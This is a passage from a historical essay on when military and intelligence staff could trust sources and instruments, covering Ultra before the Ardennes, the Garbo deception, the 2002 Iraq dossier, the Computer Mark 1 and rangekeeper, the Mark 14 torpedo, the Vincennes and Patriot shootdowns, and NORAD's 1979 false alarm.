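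How much such silence should reassure an officer depends on how often Ultra would reveal an attack beforehand. Suppose an officer puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent. If Ultra would reveal nine in ten such attacks, silence should lower that estimate to about 2 percent. If it would reveal only two in ten, silence should lower the estimate only to about 17 percent. Denning could make this kind of judgement because he had seen the traffic that a sortie by *Tirpitz* produced.

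In late 1944 the second calculation was closer to the truth for German army messages. *Records and Memory* (2025), by a former historian of Britain's signals intelligence agency, quotes an internal history that traffic analysts wrote in the summer of 1945. These analysts studied the pattern of radio signals without needing to read them. The Germans sent so few messages in November that the codebreakers broke the main German army key in the west only three times. The Germans had also ordered radio silences, one of them to hide the transfer of a panzer army. The analysts wrote that anyone using decrypts to advise commanders should know about such gaps.

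One of them, Neil Webster, remembered something more dramatic forty years later. He and a colleague had read a message that set up a new radio network for the armoured divisions and ordered them to keep silent. At a meeting, his unit discussed whether to tell Hut 3 that this looked like preparation for an offensive, and decided not to, partly for fear of looking silly. A colleague later told Webster that Hut 3 had its own suspicions but thought broad conclusions were for Supreme Headquarters to draw. *Records and Memory* treats the story with some caution, since Webster wrote it without access to the surviving records. It also disputes his verdict that the decision led to deaths, because the commands did not particularly welcome interpretation from Bletchley.

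General Omar Bradley, whose army group held the Ardennes, also blamed the Germans' use of telephone lines and excessive reliance on Ultra. Van Doren (2005), in *A Historic Failure in the Social Domain*, rejects this explanation. Bradley offered it only after Ultra became public; he had earlier called the thin front a calculated risk. Field commands were also still receiving some 40 to 50 Ultra signals a day about the western front. Van Doren finds 29 messages or groups of messages between September and 15 December that were relevant to the German preparations. They showed the new Sixth Panzer Army refitting and moving west of the Rhine, fighter aircraft gathering to support an operation, and requests for reconnaissance of the Meuse crossings.

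The Americans could also read the reports of Japan's ambassador in Berlin. In September Hitler told him that he planned to begin a large offensive in the west at the start of November. In mid-November the German foreign minister told him that Germany still intended to attack.

Some staffs drew the right conclusion. On 14 December General Strong, Eisenhower's intelligence chief, warned Bradley that the Germans might attack in the Ardennes. Bradley said he knew of the danger and had chosen divisions to send there if necessary, then dismissed Strong with "Let them come!"

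Van Doren's evidence has weaknesses too. Anyone who knows the date and place of an attack can pick 29 suggestive items out of several thousand. Most of the German statements gave no place, and the date Hitler gave had passed. Van Doren also argues that staffs could not have relied too much on Ultra because they needed other sources to make sense of each message, but they could have used those sources to interpret Ultra and still ignored them when Ultra produced little or nothing.

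The strong version of the claim is therefore false, because Ultra did provide signs of an attack and some people expected one. A narrower version holds, because the decrypts contained no explicit order for an attack in the Ardennes, and many officers gave that absence more weight than the broken keys could justify. Bradley's case looks different because he had heard the warning and discounted it. A fuller set of decrypts might not have changed his mind.

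Two American headquarters differed on whether to keep their other intelligence work independent of Ultra. At Bradley's army group, the officer who tracked German units saw Ultra and used it to guide how the staff read everything else. At the Third Army, next to the Ardennes sector, the intelligence chief kept Ultra from the equivalent officer, who worked out the German positions from other sources. The chief then compared the result with Ultra, which preserved a check that the army group had given up. On 9 December he warned General Patton about the forces massing opposite the neighbouring corps, and Patton authorised limited planning for an attack there. One good warning does not prove that the method caused it.

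### Garbo, 1944: a good record that the enemy had built

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard living in Britain, was one of Germany's most trusted agents, but he was working for the British, who called him Garbo. He claimed to run a large network of informants, nearly all of whom he and his British case officer had invented. To build his reputation, they gave the Germans true information that was often harmless or too late to use. Hours before the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, they sent a warning timed so that the Germans could do little with it.

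In the early hours of 9 June Garbo sent his most famous message, arguing that the Normandy landings were a diversion to draw away German reserves and that the main attack would probably fall on the Pas de Calais, farther up the coast. The message reached Hitler's headquarters. On 10 June the German high command halted the 1st SS Panzer Division, which it had ordered from Belgium to Normandy, and kept it near Calais.

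The German commanders knew that the report came from a spy in Britain and knew his record, but not that their enemy had chosen which of his reports would be right. A track record supports trust only if whoever supplies the successes isn't also planning the failure, and the commanders could not have told from the record whether this was so.

They also could not check him against their other agents. Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II* describes how the British had taken over the entire German spy network in Britain. The same people were writing for Garbo and the other agents, so a second agent who agreed with him added no independent evidence. American planners made a similar mistake in 1999, though no enemy was deceiving them, when several databases shared the error that led them to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Extensive air reconnaissance of southern England might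 have shown that the army supposed to attack Calais did not exist, but by 1944 the Luftwaffe could manage very little of it.

The British, by contrast, could test their deception through Ultra. They read German messages to see whether the enemy believed a story, and adjusted it if the messages showed doubt. Deutsch adds that even silence from Ultra could be a sign that the deception was going well.

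Historians differ over how much the message of 9 June achieved. Roger Hesketh, who helped run the deception and wrote its internal history, credited Garbo with stopping the panzer division. Field Marshal Keitel, the head of the German high command, agreed when interviewers showed him the message after the war. This is limited evidence, because he was recalling one report among many from two years earlier, and the message in front of him suggested the answer. More sceptical historians, such as Mary Kathryn Barbier, think accounts of the invasion have exaggerated what the deception achieved.

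German commanders had expected a landing at Calais long before Garbo's message, and their own intelligence staff greatly overestimated the number of Allied divisions in Britain. Deutsch gives deception as a whole enormous weight in the Normandy campaign but does not single out this message. The message most likely strengthened a belief the Germans already held and helped settle a decision about one division. That is a large effect for a single agent's report, but smaller than the popular claim that Garbo saved the invasion would suggest.

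### Iraq, 2002: specialists who never saw the report

In September 2002 the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's banned weapons. MI6 had just received a report from what it called "a new source on trial" that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. The Butler Review, a 2004 official inquiry into the intelligence, found that this report had a major effect on how certain the dossier sounded.

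The leader in this case, Tony Blair, was a prime minister rather than a military commander, and he knew more about the report's source than the experts did. On 12 September the head of MI6 briefed him on the source, stressing that it was potentially important but unproven. Brian Jones and his staff at the Defence Intelligence Staff, who specialised in such weapons, never saw the report, because MI6 wanted to protect the source and sent the report only to a very small group of senior readers.

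Jones's superiors did see the report and thought it justified the dossier's firm language. The Butler Review judged that Jones's staff were among the few people in British intelligence who could properly assess the report's reliability and significance. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which was responsible for the dossier, had no reason to know that they had been left out, and could reasonably assume that the experts had examined the evidence, as they normally would. MI6's own technical experts had taken only a preliminary view that the report should go out.

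A second report from the same source, later that month, described chemical agent in glass containers. In early October someone pointed out to MI6 that chemical munitions did not typically use glass, and that the film *The Rock* had wrongly shown nerve agent in glass beads. A weapons specialist could have raised this objection at once. MI6 nevertheless issued an edited combination of the two reports in April 2003, after the invasion of Iraq had begun, and did not withdraw the intelligence until July. When its officers interviewed the man who had supposedly supplied the information, he denied having done so, which meant that the chain of authority, in Hardwig's terms, apparently had no source at its end.

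Other sources were weak too. By the time of the inquiry, MI6 had withdrawn the reports of one of its five main human sources on Iraq's weapons, had serious doubts about much of what a second had passed on, and had found that a third was partly repeating what he had heard from his circle. It still considered the remaining two reliable, and their reports had been less alarming than those of the other three.

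Witnesses disagreed about why MI6 had not caught these problems earlier. Two blamed a reorganisation in the 1990s that put the officers who checked reports under team leaders whose job was to produce them. The head of MI6 mainly blamed a shortage of experienced staff, and said the checking procedures had worked where officers applied them fully. The Butler Review accepted that both the reorganisation and the staff shortage had weakened the checks, but found no deliberate distortion.

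The Butler Review concluded that the government had decided on stronger action against Iraq in the spring of 2002, months before the withdrawn report existed, and that new intelligence did not prompt the decision. The report was therefore not the cause of the war, but it made the public case sound firmer than the evidence allowed. The Review accepted that new sources need protection, but found no obstacle that could not be overcome to showing the report to Jones's staff, who already handled secret intelligence.

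## How much did naval officers understand of their fire-control computers?

Secrecy inside an organisation caused much of the harm in these intelligence cases. Warships' fire-control computers were also secret, but only from outsiders. U.S. Navy crews could read a manual of more than 400 pages explaining how their computer worked, and their superiors urged them to do so. But nobody could redo the computer's calculations while the guns were firing, so officers had to rely on its output in battle.

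### Why a gun needs a prediction

A ship moving at 30 knots covers nearly 17 yards every second. If a shell takes 30 seconds to reach it, the ship will have moved about 500 yards since the gun fired, so a gun pointed straight at it will miss.

Warships in 1800 fought at 20 to 50 yards, as Clymer notes in *The Mechanical Analog Computers of Hannibal Ford and William Newell* (1993), so aiming their guns took little calculation. By the First World War, fleets were opening fire at 20,000 yards. At that range, gravity, wind and wear in the gun barrel all affect where the shell lands, and the spin that steadies the shell also makes it drift sideways. The rolling of the ship also disturbs the aim of both the guns and the sights.

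From 1911 the U.S. Navy used the Mark 2 plotting board. An officer marked each measured range against the time and drew a line through the marks. The slope of the line gave the range rate, or how fast the range was changing, and he could extend the line to estimate the range a short time ahead. Anyone looking at the board could see where the answer came from. But the line was based on past ranges, so it lagged when either ship turned. In 1916 a Navy board recommended building a machine that could keep up with these turns.

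### The rangekeeper and its two wires

Hannibal Ford, an engineer who had designed typewriter mechanisms and a speed control for the New York subway, built the rangekeeper. The Navy tested it on the battleship *Texas* in 1916, and by early 1918 every American dreadnought had at least one.

An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare describes how crews used the rangekeeper. The device continuously calculated the range from their own ship's course and speed, which instruments measured, and the target's, which the crew estimated. A disc on its face turned to show the target's estimated course, and a button on the disc marked the target's estimated speed. Two wires lay over the disc, one for the observed range and one for the observed bearing (the target's direction). The wires crossed over the button if the estimates were right, so the operator could see an error at once and tell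 roughly what to change from which wire was off and by how much.

Crews could make this comparison before firing. Previously, they could only really test their aim by firing and seeing where the shells fell.

Comparing predictions with observations was valuable enough to justify giving up some automation. The first rangekeepers took the target's bearing directly from the ship's data-transmission system. Later ones showed the predicted bearing beside the observed one, and the operator matched the two by hand. Ford's company also added a plotter that recorded observed ranges so the crew could compare them with predicted ranges.

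However, the wires could cross over the button even when the aim was wrong. If a range finder always read 300 yards too long, the range would still appear to change at the right rate. Predictions and observations would agree, but the shells would land beyond the target. The comparison also tested only the estimate of the target's movement, not the allowances for wind or a worn barrel.

Some of the fleet did not welcome the rangekeeper. Clymer reports that some senior officers preferred the plotting boards, where they could "see" the situation at a glance. According to Weapons and Warfare, gunnery exercises were often too simple to need a rangekeeper. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, had to explain that the machine was meant for battle, where ships would turn often and visibility would be poor. Both accounts may be true, but only Clymer's is about opacity, and the officers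 he describes could fall back on a method they understood. Harder exercises and growing familiarity eventually led the fleet to accept the rangekeeper.

### From observation to gun order

In the Second World War the Navy's standard machine for aiming 5-inch guns at ships and aircraft was the Computer Mark 1, also from Ford's company. The Bureau of Ordnance's *Computer Mark I and Mods* (1945), the manual known as OP 1064, gives its price as about $75,000. The machine contained thousands of gears and shafts, but most of them only carried motion from one part to another. A few kinds of mechanism, repeated many times, did the calculating. The rotation of a shaft represented each quantity. One turn of a range shaft, for example, might stand for 100 yards. A differential, a set of gears much like the one in a car's axle, added the turns of two shafts.

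The computer received measurements from around the ship. A gun director, a rotating station high above the deck, measured the target's range, bearing and elevation. A gyroscope measured the tilt of the deck, and other instruments supplied the ship's own course and speed. No instrument could measure the target's course and speed directly, so an officer in the director estimated them. The officer telephoned the figures to the plotting room below decks, where operators entered them into the computer with hand cranks.

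The computer first split each ship's speed into a part along the line of sight, which changes the range, and a part across it, which changes the bearing. OP 1064 gives an example that anyone with a table of sines can check. Own ship is stationary, and the target is 20,000 yards away at a bearing of 90 degrees from own ship's bow. The target steams at 30 knots for two minutes. Its target angle, the angle between its bow and the line back to own ship, is 20 degrees, so it is mostly approaching. According to OP 1064, the range falls by about 1,900 yards, to 18,100, and the bearing increases by about 2 degrees.

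The textbook chapter Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Surface Fire Control Problem* gives one knot as 0.563 yards per second. The rest is trigonometry:

- Distance travelled: 30 × 0.563 × 120 seconds ≈ 2,027 yards
- Distance towards own ship: 2,027 × cos 20° ≈ 1,905 yards
- Distance across the line of sight: 2,027 × sin 20° ≈ 693 yards
- New range: √((20,000 − 1,905)² + 693²) ≈ 18,108 yards, a fall of 1,892
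- Change in bearing: arctan(693 ÷ 18,095) ≈ 2.2°

In a companion example the target angle is 80 degrees, so the target is mostly crossing. It travels just as far, but the range falls by only 250 yards and the bearing changes by about 6 degrees. It is easy to overestimate the change in range. At first, 30 × cos 80°, or 5.2 knots, of the target's speed closes the range, and at that rate the target would come 352 yards nearer in two minutes. But the line of sight turns as the target crosses, and by the end only 2.2 knots of its speed closes the range.

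The computer avoided this mistake by using integrators, which continuously added up very small changes. In each range integrator, a motor turned a disc at a constant speed to represent time, and two steel balls pressed against the disc passed its motion to a roller. The faster the range was changing, the farther the balls sat from the disc's centre and the faster the roller turned. The roller's total number of turns gave the total change in range.

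The computer sent its predicted changes to the director, where they moved the sights. The sights stayed on the target only if the computer's estimates of the target's course and speed were right. When the sights drifted off, the director crew brought them back with handwheels while pressing a key that sent the corrections to the computer, which revised its estimates. The Bureau calls this rate control and describes it as the main job in operating the computer. It insists that the crew were in no sense auxiliary, because the system was far from fully automatic.

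Once the estimates had settled, the guns could fire accurately even if smoke hid the target, as long as it kept the same course and speed. If it turned, the crew had to begin rate control again, but if they could neither see it nor track it by radar, they might not know it had turned.

To aim the guns, the computer multiplied the same rates by the shell's time of flight. In the first example, a shell that took 30 seconds would have to land about 476 yards nearer than the target's present position and 173 yards to the right of it. The time of flight depends on the distance to the predicted position, which depends on the time of flight, so the computer kept using each to recalculate the other. This stage also allowed for gravity, drift, wind and the speed at which the shell left the gun. The last stage corrected for the tilt of the guns on the rolling deck. The computer then sent the guns the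 angles for turning and for raising the barrel, and a setting for the shell's fuze.

An officer could check a step like the one in the manual's example with a pencil, but not in time to aim a gun. According to *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, calculation by hand has no practical value in modern gunnery because it takes too long. Artillery units on land, by contrast, had time to calculate firing data twice. At sea, hand calculation was still useful before firing, since a crew could test the computer on a problem with a known answer. The U.S. Navy's *Computer Mark I and Modifications* (1947), an 871-page maintenance manual, sets out tests for keeping the machine calibrated aboard ship.

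### The errors the designers accepted

A Computer Mark 1 in perfect order still gave slightly wrong answers because its designers had replaced some exact equations with simpler ones that needed fewer parts. In the *OP1064 Appendix*, the Bureau explains that a machine equally accurate for every combination of inputs would have been several times as large. It calls the errors from these deliberate simplifications "Class B" errors. It also warns that a standard set of 15 test problems checked only whether the mechanism was in order, and did not show the average or largest possible Class B error.

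One of the simplified equations dealt with deck tilt. The director turned on a track parallel to the deck, so when the ship rolled, it measured the target's bearing on a slope. The computer needed the horizontal bearing. The *Detailed Description*, the third part of OP 1064, gives the correction as:

jB′r = K[Zd(L − L cos 2B′r) + K₁L · L sin 2B′r]

Here B′r is the bearing measured on the sloping deck, and jB′r is the correction to add to it. L is the deck's tilt along the line of sight, Zd is its tilt across the line of sight, and K and K₁ are constants set by gear ratios. A target dead ahead is an easy test of the equation. B′r is then zero, its cosine is 1 and its sine is 0, so both terms vanish. The correction should be zero in this case, because the bow and the target are in the same vertical plane however much the deck tilts.

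The Bureau admits that the doubled angle, 2B′r, is difficult to visualise and does not occur in the exact equation. The designers used it to approximate terms that would otherwise have needed a long chain of mechanisms. An operator could therefore trace every gear in this part of the machine without seeing why the formula worked. But the designers could compare the approximation with the exact equation, and the Bureau could tell crews how large the error might be. In a sharp turn that rolled the ship by 20 degrees, it could reach about one degree.

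Larger errors arose when the target was more than 70 degrees above the horizon, when the deck tilted by more than 20 degrees, or when the crew continued rate control at a range below 1,500 yards. Some of these limits were reasonable. A gun raised to 80 degrees would have to swing about 56 degrees each way to counteract a 15-degree tilt. On a destroyer, the mount would sometimes have to turn at 60 degrees per second, twice its top speed, so an exact answer would have been of little use.

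The 1,500-yard limit was more deceptive. The computer used a cam, a disc with a shaped edge or groove, to work out the reciprocal of the range. The cam's curve ended at 1,500 yards, so when the target came closer, the computer kept calculating as if the range were still 1,500 yards. Its predicted bearing then changed too slowly, and the sights fell behind the target. When the crew moved them back on to the target, the computer could account for the correction only by raising its estimate of the target's speed. The sights might then follow the target well while the computer aimed the guns using the wrong speed.

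A good record at longer ranges would not have warned anyone about this. Someone had to know about the cam, or at least the rule that came from it. The Bureau therefore wanted operators to learn when these errors became large enough to make the gun orders unreliable, so they could help decide whether firing was justified.

Crews could also use their knowledge to work around a limit of the computer, which could not handle a target losing height at more than 250 knots, as a dive bomber might. An aircraft diving at the ship moves almost straight down the line of sight, so its diving speed is nearly the same as the range rate, the rate at which its distance from the ship changes. The crew therefore set the target's horizontal speed and rate of climb to zero and cranked in its estimated diving speed by hand as the range rate.

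### What the splashes could show

Once the guns fired at a ship, spotters watched for the splashes and called out corrections. "Up" increased the range and "down" reduced it, while "left" and "right" moved the shells sideways. This was an independent check, because where a shell lands doesn't depend on what anyone has calculated. It revealed the combined effect of every error, including the ones that the two wires missed, such as a faulty range finder or a wrong guess about the wind. (Submarine crews had no comparable view of how deep a Mark 14 torpedo was running.)

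Spotting could not show why shells missed. If they landed 300 yards too far, the range might be wrong or the gun charge stronger than expected, and the same correction would deal with either for the moment. The crew also had to wait for the first shells to land before correcting the next. Clymer notes that splashes became harder to judge as ranges increased, even in the clearest weather. Against aircraft nearly overhead, spotting could fail altogether. If the target rose from 75 to 80 degrees of elevation between the firing and the correction, the error grew so much that the correction was almost useless.

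### Who understood the machine?

The Bureau of Ordnance wanted operators to understand the computer as well as run it. In the *Detailed Description* it argues that operators who know how the computer works inside will trust it, remember their instructions more easily and cope better with emergencies. Operators who have only memorised instructions are likely to overlook signs of trouble and keep going until something breaks.

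In one of the Bureau's examples, an operator finds a crank set to manual when it should be on automatic. Moving it might make the computer's outputs change violently and endanger the men at the guns or in the director. An operator who understands the machine will know whether that will happen. The Bureau adds that such an operator can notice the director crew's mistakes and judge the tips that crews get by word of mouth from other ships.

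The Bureau told its readers that they did not have to be mechanical engineers, though it assumed they already knew the basic mechanisms and the general problem of fire control. Readers with only a general interest could stop after the first part of OP 1064. According to the textbook, officers needed a complete understanding of the operating principles but did not have to master the details of construction.

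These books are good evidence of what the Navy wanted its people to know, but less so of what they knew. The warning about memorised instructions suggests that some operators had learned little else. But a fire-control crew as a whole probably understood a great deal, because some members had to constantly compare the computer's predictions with the target for rate control, and others had to test and repair the machine.

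The captain needed to know much less. None of these books sets out what a captain should understand about the computer, and a captain could fight the ship without ever seeing the deck-tilt equation. Many captains had presumably studied gunnery earlier in their careers, perhaps on an older machine. But they would have depended on the gunnery officer and the plotting-room crew to tell them the state of a particular calculation.

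The designers understood the whole mechanism. Ford's company prepared OP 1064 for the Bureau, and Clymer reports that it worked out a full set of Class B errors for each of its products. But according to Clymer, designers had prepared for an enemy that behaved like a towed target some miles away. Japanese dive bombers, torpedo planes and kamikazes came in close and fast, and the system that included the Computer Mark 1 was much less accurate against them.

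The captain therefore relied on others to understand the computer, and they were unusually easy to consult because they were on the same ship. They had a manual that explained the computer and tests that could show whether it was working. This is a reasonable precedent for relying on a decision-support system whose calculations somebody on the staff can trace. It is a much weaker precedent for relying on a system that even its makers cannot explain, although the two wires and the splashes would have helped a crew just as much if nobody had understood the machine.

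## When did trusted instruments fail without their users knowing?

American submariners had no splashes to guide them. Their main torpedo had serious faults for the first 21 months of the war with Japan, and the Bureau of Ordnance at first blamed the men who fired it. Three later failures were much shorter. In 1979 a simulated nuclear attack appeared on live warning screens, and officers rejected it in under six minutes, according to the official account. In 1988 a cruiser's crew misread their radar data and shot down an airliner within minutes. In 2003 Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft ten days apart.

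The large differences in complexity among these instruments explain little about how long each error lasted. An error ended when somebody made an independent check and someone with authority believed the result.

### The torpedo that ran too deep

The designers of the Mark 14 torpedo wanted it to pass under a ship, where a secret device called the Mark 6 exploder would sense the hull's effect on the earth's magnetic field and set off the warhead. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, a second mechanism in the same device should have set off the warhead on contact.

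The torpedo controlled its depth by measuring water pressure, which increases with depth. But water rushing past the moving torpedo also changed the pressure on its surface. According to F. J. Milford's technical history for the Naval Submarine League, the extra pressure at the nose of a torpedo moving at 45 knots equals that of 88 feet of sea water, while near the tail the pressure falls below its still-water value. The designers had moved the depth control from the front of the torpedo to the tail, close to the rudders it operated. There it registered too little pressure and steered the torpedo down until the reading matched the setting. A shortfall about a ninth as large as the extra pressure at the nose would make a torpedo run ten feet too deep.

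The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, tested torpedoes with a recorder that measured depth by pressure, as the torpedo's own depth control did. The recorder happened to sit where the torpedo's motion lowered the pressure by almost the same amount as at the depth control. If a torpedo set for 10 feet ran at 20, both instruments registered 10 feet. Checking the recorder in a tank would not have revealed the error, because it read correctly in still water.

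Newport occasionally made an independent check by firing a torpedo through a net, where the hole showed its path. But nets sagged and drifted in the slightest current, and according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history, the staff believed the recorder whenever the two disagreed. Fleet exercises could not show which was right, because a torpedo cost about $10,000 and crews set their practice shots to pass under the target, where nobody measured the depth. The Bureau had also increased the explosive charge from 507 pounds to 668, which made the real warheads heavier than the practice heads.

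In 1938 a destroyer command off California found that half its practice torpedoes had malfunctioned. Many surfaced with mud on their heads in water 90 feet deep, so they had evidently hit the bottom. The Bureau sent an officer to investigate, but he gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance or rough handling than to the mud.

Newport's own tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. After complaints from the first war patrols, Newport repeated the tests early in 1942, found the same error and attributed it to the heavier warhead. The warhead was a real cause, and finding it probably made people less inclined to look for another. *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) describes how the Bureau initially blamed the failed attacks on operator error. The Navy removed a number of captains from command for supposed incompetence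 or timidity. Some deserved it, but the faulty torpedoes had also hurt the captains' results.

In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken over the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, had his crews fire torpedoes at a net off Australia. The submarine *Skipjack* fired one set for 10 feet, and it cut the net at 25, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*. Milford gives the likely error from these tests as about 11 feet. The Bureau of Ordnance criticised Lockwood's method, with some reason, since it had had trouble with nets itself. But Admiral King, the head of the Navy, intervened, and further firings confirmed that the torpedoes ran too deep. On 1 August the Bureau admitted an average error of ten feet. By the time of Lockwood's tests, Pacific Fleet submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes and achieved very little with them.

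The Bureau still did not know why the torpedoes ran deep, but the captains could correct for it without knowing the cause by subtracting ten feet from every depth setting.

### The faults behind the first one

While torpedoes were passing far beneath their targets, nobody could fairly judge either part of the exploder. Once the depth was right, many more torpedoes exploded early or failed to explode at all.

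The exploder's magnetic part responded to changes in the horizontal component of the earth's field. Around Newport the field slopes down at about 60 degrees, and a ship there produces a sharp change close to its keel. Nearer the equator, where the field is flatter, the device worked much less well. There were few tests that could have revealed this. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*, which defends the Bureau on some points, counts only two live tests of the exploder before the war, both in 1926, and it worked in one of them.

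In April 1943 the submarine *Tunney* fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from short range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded early and only lightly damaged one carrier. Nearly every captain who suspected the exploder asked permission to switch off its magnetic part, and their superiors refused. Cox reports that some captains switched it off anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had needed so many torpedoes. By ignoring the captains, their superiors had made the reports less reliable, because some no longer described the weapon as the Bureau had issued it.

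By this time Lockwood commanded the Pacific Fleet's submarines. He combined the captains' complaints with decoded Japanese messages that mentioned torpedoes exploding early. These messages were especially good evidence because the Japanese had no reason to make excuses for American captains. Admiral Nimitz agreed to disable the magnetic part, and the order went out on 24 June 1943.

Exactly a month later the submarine *Tinosa*, acting on a tip from codebreakers, attacked Japan's largest tanker. It fired 15 torpedoes, of which 13 hit and only two exploded, according to Pacific Wrecks (1943). The Submarine Force Museum quotes the patrol report of *Tinosa*'s captain, Lieutenant Commander Daspit. After the tanker stopped, he fired one torpedo after another into it and recorded "Hit. No apparent effect." One bounced off and leapt clear of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw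 this," he wrote. He saved one torpedo for the base to examine, but the inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

Lockwood's staff then fired three torpedoes at a cliff in Hawaii, and one failed to explode. Someone took a dud apart and found bent metal. The contact mechanism had worked well in older torpedoes at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 travelled at 46.3. Because the force of a head-on impact rises with the square of the speed, the Mark 14 hit with nearly twice the force. The impact bent the pins that guided the firing mechanism, which could then miss the caps it was supposed to strike. Glancing hits were gentler and more often worked, so a captain who achieved the ideal right-angled shot was more likely to get a dud. The Navy told captains to aim for oblique hits until workshops could fit lighter parts, and it had corrected the contact fault by September.

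*Torpedoes* blames the long delay on the Bureau's misplaced confidence in its earlier work, and denies that officials were covering up mistakes. This is the Bureau's own account, but it is plausible, because the fleet's reports often contradicted each other and the Mark 14 did sink ships. Milford also thinks that submariners later exaggerated their part in the repairs, though he faults the Bureau for stubbornly resisting complaints. Firing torpedoes into a net or a cliff ruled out the captain's aim as the explanation, which people could always suspect after a single miss at sea.

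### USS *Vincennes*: good data, wrong aircraft

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Suspicion fell on Aegis, the ship's network of radars and computers, but Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy's inquiry blamed the system's operators.

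Aircraft carry "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponders, which answer coded radio queries. Flight 655 was answering on Mode III, the civilian channel, while a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas was answering on Mode II. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes how an operator on *Vincennes* attributed the Mode II signal to the airliner as it took off. The officer in charge of air defence knew about the civilian signal too, but Iranian military aircraft often sent both, so it did not rule out a fighter. He had a sailor check the airliner timetable, but the sailor did not find the flight. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

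The aircraft's change in height would have been a better test, because an attacking fighter would probably descend and a departing airliner would climb. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* explains how this check also went wrong. Captain Will Rogers asked about the contact by its tracking number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. That was true of 4474, but the computer had by then reassigned the number to a U.S. Navy jet descending towards its carrier. The airliner was now 4131, which the ship's radar showed climbing.

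The computer's measurements were right, but it had changed a label that people were using to ask about them. When Rogers tried to check, he received an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. The common verdict that the machine was right and the crew wrong therefore needs a small correction.

The crew of another American ship, *Sides*, was tracking the same plane, judged it non-hostile and turned to other matters only seconds before *Vincennes* fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. Anyone aboard *Vincennes* could also have exposed the mistake by reading out the height of track 4131. The inquiry faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately verifying what he passed to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*.

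After the attack, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated the error. He announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing at 10,000 feet, below 475 miles per hour and inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Aegis had recorded its data on tape, so investigators could check what the crew remembered. Without the tapes, the crew's honest but mistaken testimony might have remained the official version. The Defense Secretary approved Fogarty's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) on 19 August, nearly seven weeks after the attack.

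### Patriot: an error the crew could hardly see

The Patriot missile system's computer tracked objects in the air and classified them, a task that people had got wrong on *Vincennes*. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators saw its conclusions as icons on a screen. An icon for a missile looked the same whether or not there was a missile, whereas a rangekeeper's operator could see the two wires move apart when an estimate was wrong.

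In the early hours of 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

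The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Defense Secretary, still called Patriot's missile defence in that war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage. That record is little evidence of how well the system could recognise aircraft. The nine missiles arrived amid about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft, or more than 4,000 per missile.

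With such a ratio, a large share of the alarms from even a very reliable classifier can be false. If Patriot had recognised every real missile and mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 13 alarms over the whole war, nine of them real and four false. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time.

IFF should have caught these mistakes, but the Defense Science Board found that the military mode had performed very poorly. The same problem had appeared in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had ever fixed it. Batteries also had weak links to other radars, and the Board said a battery could be "very much alone", with little outside information to check its own screen against.

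Crews had little preparation for doubting the screen. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack that would leave no time for debate. For 12 years their officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles, and an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) admitted that some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied. The British inquiry, as The Register (2004) reports, likewise described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology, though it also blamed a failure of the Tornado's own IFF. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the Army, criticised both the way the Army had automated Patriot and the training it gave the people who were supposed to supervise it. (Later experiments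 have tested how readily people defer to algorithms in general.)

Some users had noticed the problem. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who travelled with a battery, said in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) that crews saw ballistic missiles on their screens that did not exist, and others that were actually American aircraft. They wondered which targets were real. Unlike the submariners, they could not test their weapon by firing at a net, and they had only moments to decide. The loss of the Tornado showed that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but did not prevent the second shootdown ten days later.

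The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, but this would help only if they also had other information to judge by. An operator who can veto a launch but sees only the computer's icon is guessing, and a wrong veto during a real missile attack could also kill people. The Board also proposed a working IFF and safe corridors for returning aircraft, which would have given crews information that did not come from Patriot's own classification.

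### The attack that the sensors did not see

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed a mass Soviet missile attack. NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to other command posts, including Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, and the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon. Several headquarters therefore saw the same attack at once, but this did not confirm the warning, because they had all received it from NORAD's computers.

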